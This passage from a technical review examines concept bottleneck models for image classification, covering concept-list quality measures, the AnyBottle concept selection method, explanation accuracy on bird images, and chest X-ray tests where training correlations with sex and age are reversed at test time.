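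The bottleneck model with sensible concepts was also less accurate, reaching 82.3% with ordinary training, while a linear classifier on the same image features reached 91.3%. Training the bottleneck to imitate the linear classifier's outputs raised its accuracy to 85.5%. On Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the same technique raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still well below the linear classifier's 47.3%.

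Imitation could also transfer a shortcut, because training rewards the bottleneck for matching the mistakes of a classifier that relies on water. Tapli and colleagues didn't test this, but they call for research into whether the imitating models leak information about the label.

### Do the concepts fit the images?

CBM-Suite also includes a way to check a concept list before anyone trains a bottleneck on it. A vision-language model scores every concept for an image, and the researchers standardise the scores and keep the 100 highest. They convert these scores cᵢ into shares that add up to one,

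pᵢ = exp(cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ),

and calculate the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is low when a few concepts have much larger shares than the rest, and reaches its maximum, log 100 = 4.61, when all 100 have equal shares. The values in brackets below are exp(H), the number of equally active concepts that would give the same entropy.

| Concept list | ImageNet, 100 classes | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
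| Relevant to the task | 3.66 (39) | 4.31 (74) | 3.08 (22) |
| Roman law | 4.50 (90) | 4.49 (89) | 4.51 (90) |
| Random strings | 4.57 (96) | 4.55 (95) | 4.57 (96) |

The measure clearly picks out the relevant lists for everyday objects and scenes, but the difference for birds is small. List length may explain much of that difference. If all scores were independent random numbers, the 100 highest out of 2,500 would have an entropy of about 4.5. The 100 highest out of 312, the number of attributes in CUB, would have an entropy of about 4.4, because the top 100 from a shorter list include some middling scores. The bird attributes scored only slightly below 4.4.

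Low entropy also doesn't mean that a concept is a valid reason for the label. On Waterbirds, "lake" and "bamboo" would stand out clearly in many pictures and lower the entropy. Tapli and colleagues' second version of the measure, which first averages the scores within each class, would also give good scores to these concepts because their averages differ so strongly between classes. The measure can filter out Roman law terms, but someone still has to remove the spurious concepts.

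### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

AnyBottle, which Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, introduced in October 2026, builds a short concept list from the behaviour of a black box:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites image features as a few active units out of thousands, supplies a large pool of unnamed patterns.
2. The researchers train a black-box classifier, the teacher, on the same image features.
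3. In each round, the method finds the images where the bottleneck's outputs differ most from the teacher's. Within them, it looks for patches that matter to the teacher but not to the bottleneck.
4. It adds one of the patterns that are active in those patches, then retrains the bottleneck and repeats the search.
5. Once the list is complete, an automated agent can name the patterns, for example by editing images and checking how a pattern responds.

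To choose the pattern in step 4, the method calculates

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

where cⱼ lists how active pattern j is in each training image, and R is the part of the teacher's outputs that the current concepts can't explain. Suppose R is 1, 1 and 0 for three images. A pattern with activities 1, 1, 0 scores 2/√2 = 1.41, while one that is equally active in all three scores 2/√3 = 1.15. The method picks the first, which better matches what is missing.

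In a final round of training, the method repeatedly hides all concepts after a randomly chosen point in the list. The model learns to predict from only the first few concepts, so it can stop early on easy images. It needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole pool, and its accuracy stayed close to the teacher's. The exception was a skin lesion dataset with seven classes, where it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Doctors would want to check the concepts used in this kind of task, but a list that long is hard to review.

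Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is designed to match the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will too. On Waterbirds, the bottleneck might well select a pattern for water among its first, since that pattern would explain much of the teacher's behaviour.

A short list of concepts could make shortcuts easier to spot, because a person is more likely to notice "water" among a few dozen names than among thousands. Stammer and colleagues expect this benefit, but they tested neither planted shortcuts nor human reviewers. Removing the shortcut would be a separate problem, since deleting concepts from short lists has often lowered accuracy.

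### The right region with the wrong name

An explanation can identify the evidence a model used but describe it wrongly. Eisenberg and colleagues tested identification and description separately on CUB. They first tested identification by ranking each image's regions by their contribution to the prediction. Keeping only the top region preserved the prediction for 90.5% of the images, compared with 68.2% for a random region. Removing the top five regions changed 22.2% of the predictions, compared with 6.9% for random regions.

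These results show that the highlighted regions affect the model's predictions, but they don't test the concepts. Ranking the regions by attention weight alone, without concept scores, gave the same 90.5% and 22.2%.

The researchers tested the concept names by matching 279 of the model's 369 concepts to CUB attributes and comparing them with the crowdworkers' answers for each photograph. On average, 26% of the model's five highest-ranked attributes were correct, compared with 10% of random attributes. Some of the errors may be the crowdworkers', but these explanations would often give readers a wrong description of the right region. Saralajew and colleagues, in an audit, and Debole and colleagues, using measures of concept quality, had already found accurate predictions alongside unreliable concept scores.

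### Chest X-rays with reversed correlations

In medicine, people's age and sex can act as shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on a model that edits chest X-rays, notes that networks can estimate both from an X-ray. A network meant to detect an enlarged heart, which is more common in older people, may therefore partly detect age.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) built four tests around spurious correlations in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*. To create the concepts for their bottleneck, they asked GPT-4 for visual signs of each disease, such as "enlarged cardiac silhouette". BioViL, a vision-language model for medical images, compares each phrase with every part of the X-ray, and the average similarity becomes the concept score. A linear layer then predicts the disease from these scores.

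In the sex test, all training patients with a partly collapsed lung were male and all those with fluid around the lung were female. The test set reversed this. In the age test, the normal training X-rays came from patients aged 16 or younger and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or older, and the test set was again reversed. In a third version, 10% of the training images broke the pattern. The fourth test was to tell Covid-19 from other pneumonia in images from different hospitals.

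| Model | Sex | Age | Age, 10% exceptions | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.7% | 3.3% | 13.8% | 51.7% |
| LISA, a black-box robustness method | 23.0% | 2.3% | 14.2% | 51.3% |
| Linear classifier on BioViL's features | 71.6% | 9.4% | 13.7% | 51.1% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 77.4% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 51.1% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 78.9% | 32.9% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| Bottleneck of Yan and colleagues | 79.6% | 50.7% | 53.4% | 62.4% |

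The new bottleneck did best in all four tests, but its results on the age tests are still poor. A classifier that relied only on age would get every image wrong in the reversed test, while guessing would get half right. An accuracy of 50.7% means that the bottleneck relied on age much less than the other models did, but not that it could recognise abnormal lungs.

A better design would also include ordinary test images. Fay et al. (2025), in *MIMM-X*, compare three test sets: one where the training correlation holds, one where it is absent, and one where it is reversed. If accuracy is no lower on the reversed set than on the set where the correlation holds, the model has avoided the shortcut.

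The bottleneck's advantage may come partly from using few concepts. When Yan and colleagues varied the number of concepts, they used no more than 28, compared with 128 BioViL features, which leaves a classifier fewer ways to recover age. When they added a negated version of every concept, accuracy on the age test fell from 50.7% to 41.3%. The Post-hoc bottleneck may have done little better than the raw features because it was the hybrid version, which can bypass the concepts.

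The content of the list matters too. Phrases from radiologists gave 44.8% on the age test, and phrases that GPT-4 extracted from hospital reports gave 38.5%. A comparison with an equally long list of random phrases would show how much of the benefit comes from medical meaning.

On four benchmarks without planted correlations, the bottleneck was between 0.4 points worse and 1.8 points better than the linear classifier on BioViL's features. This is good evidence that using readable concepts needn't reduce accuracy on medical images, at least compared with a classifier that uses the same encoder.

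Later work has tried to choose medical concepts more carefully or correct them after training. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) presents KnoBo, a bottleneck that takes its concepts from medical documents and trains a classifier for each one on X-rays and their reports. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), He, Tang and colleagues suppress confusing concepts and strengthen useful ones that respond too weakly, without retraining the model. They chose this approach because correcting individual concepts often requires specialist knowledge and, they note, doesn't consistently help on images from unfamiliar sources.

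Named concepts can also reveal medical shortcuts in models without a concept bottleneck. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a multimodal model tested on telling normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the model's most important concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Such wires show that a doctor already suspected illness, but they don't show what is wrong with the lungs.

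A language model may be able to do some of this checking. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the shortcut is the chest drain that often accompanies a collapsed lung. The researchers take the 120 internal features that best separate X-rays with and without a collapsed lung and ask a language model how spurious each one is. One version of the question mentions tubes and drains, but another asks only whether the feature is something other than evidence of the disease, so nobody has to know the shortcut in advance.

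### Do people find more shortcuts?

The human studies of these models mostly don't measure whether explanations describe the model accurately. Srivastava and colleagues showed crowdworkers explanations from VLG-CBM and the Label-free bottleneck for each of 200 images and asked which was more reasonable. On a scale where 3 meant a tie and 5 a strong preference for VLG-CBM, the average score was 3.33. With three ratings per image, this small preference is unlikely to be chance, but an explanation can seem reasonable and still be wrong about the model.

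The editing experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues comes closer. But all 30 volunteers used concept bottlenecks, so it can't show whether they would have found the same shortcuts with heat maps or by reviewing the model's mistakes.

A direct test would give people models with and without planted shortcuts, vary the kind of explanation, and count both the shortcuts they find and their false alarms. It should include bottlenecks whose concept lists leave out the spurious feature. Someone who is shown "webbed feet" as the main reason for a correct answer may stop looking for problems, even if the score for that concept depends on the water. The explanation could then make the shortcut harder to find than no explanation would.
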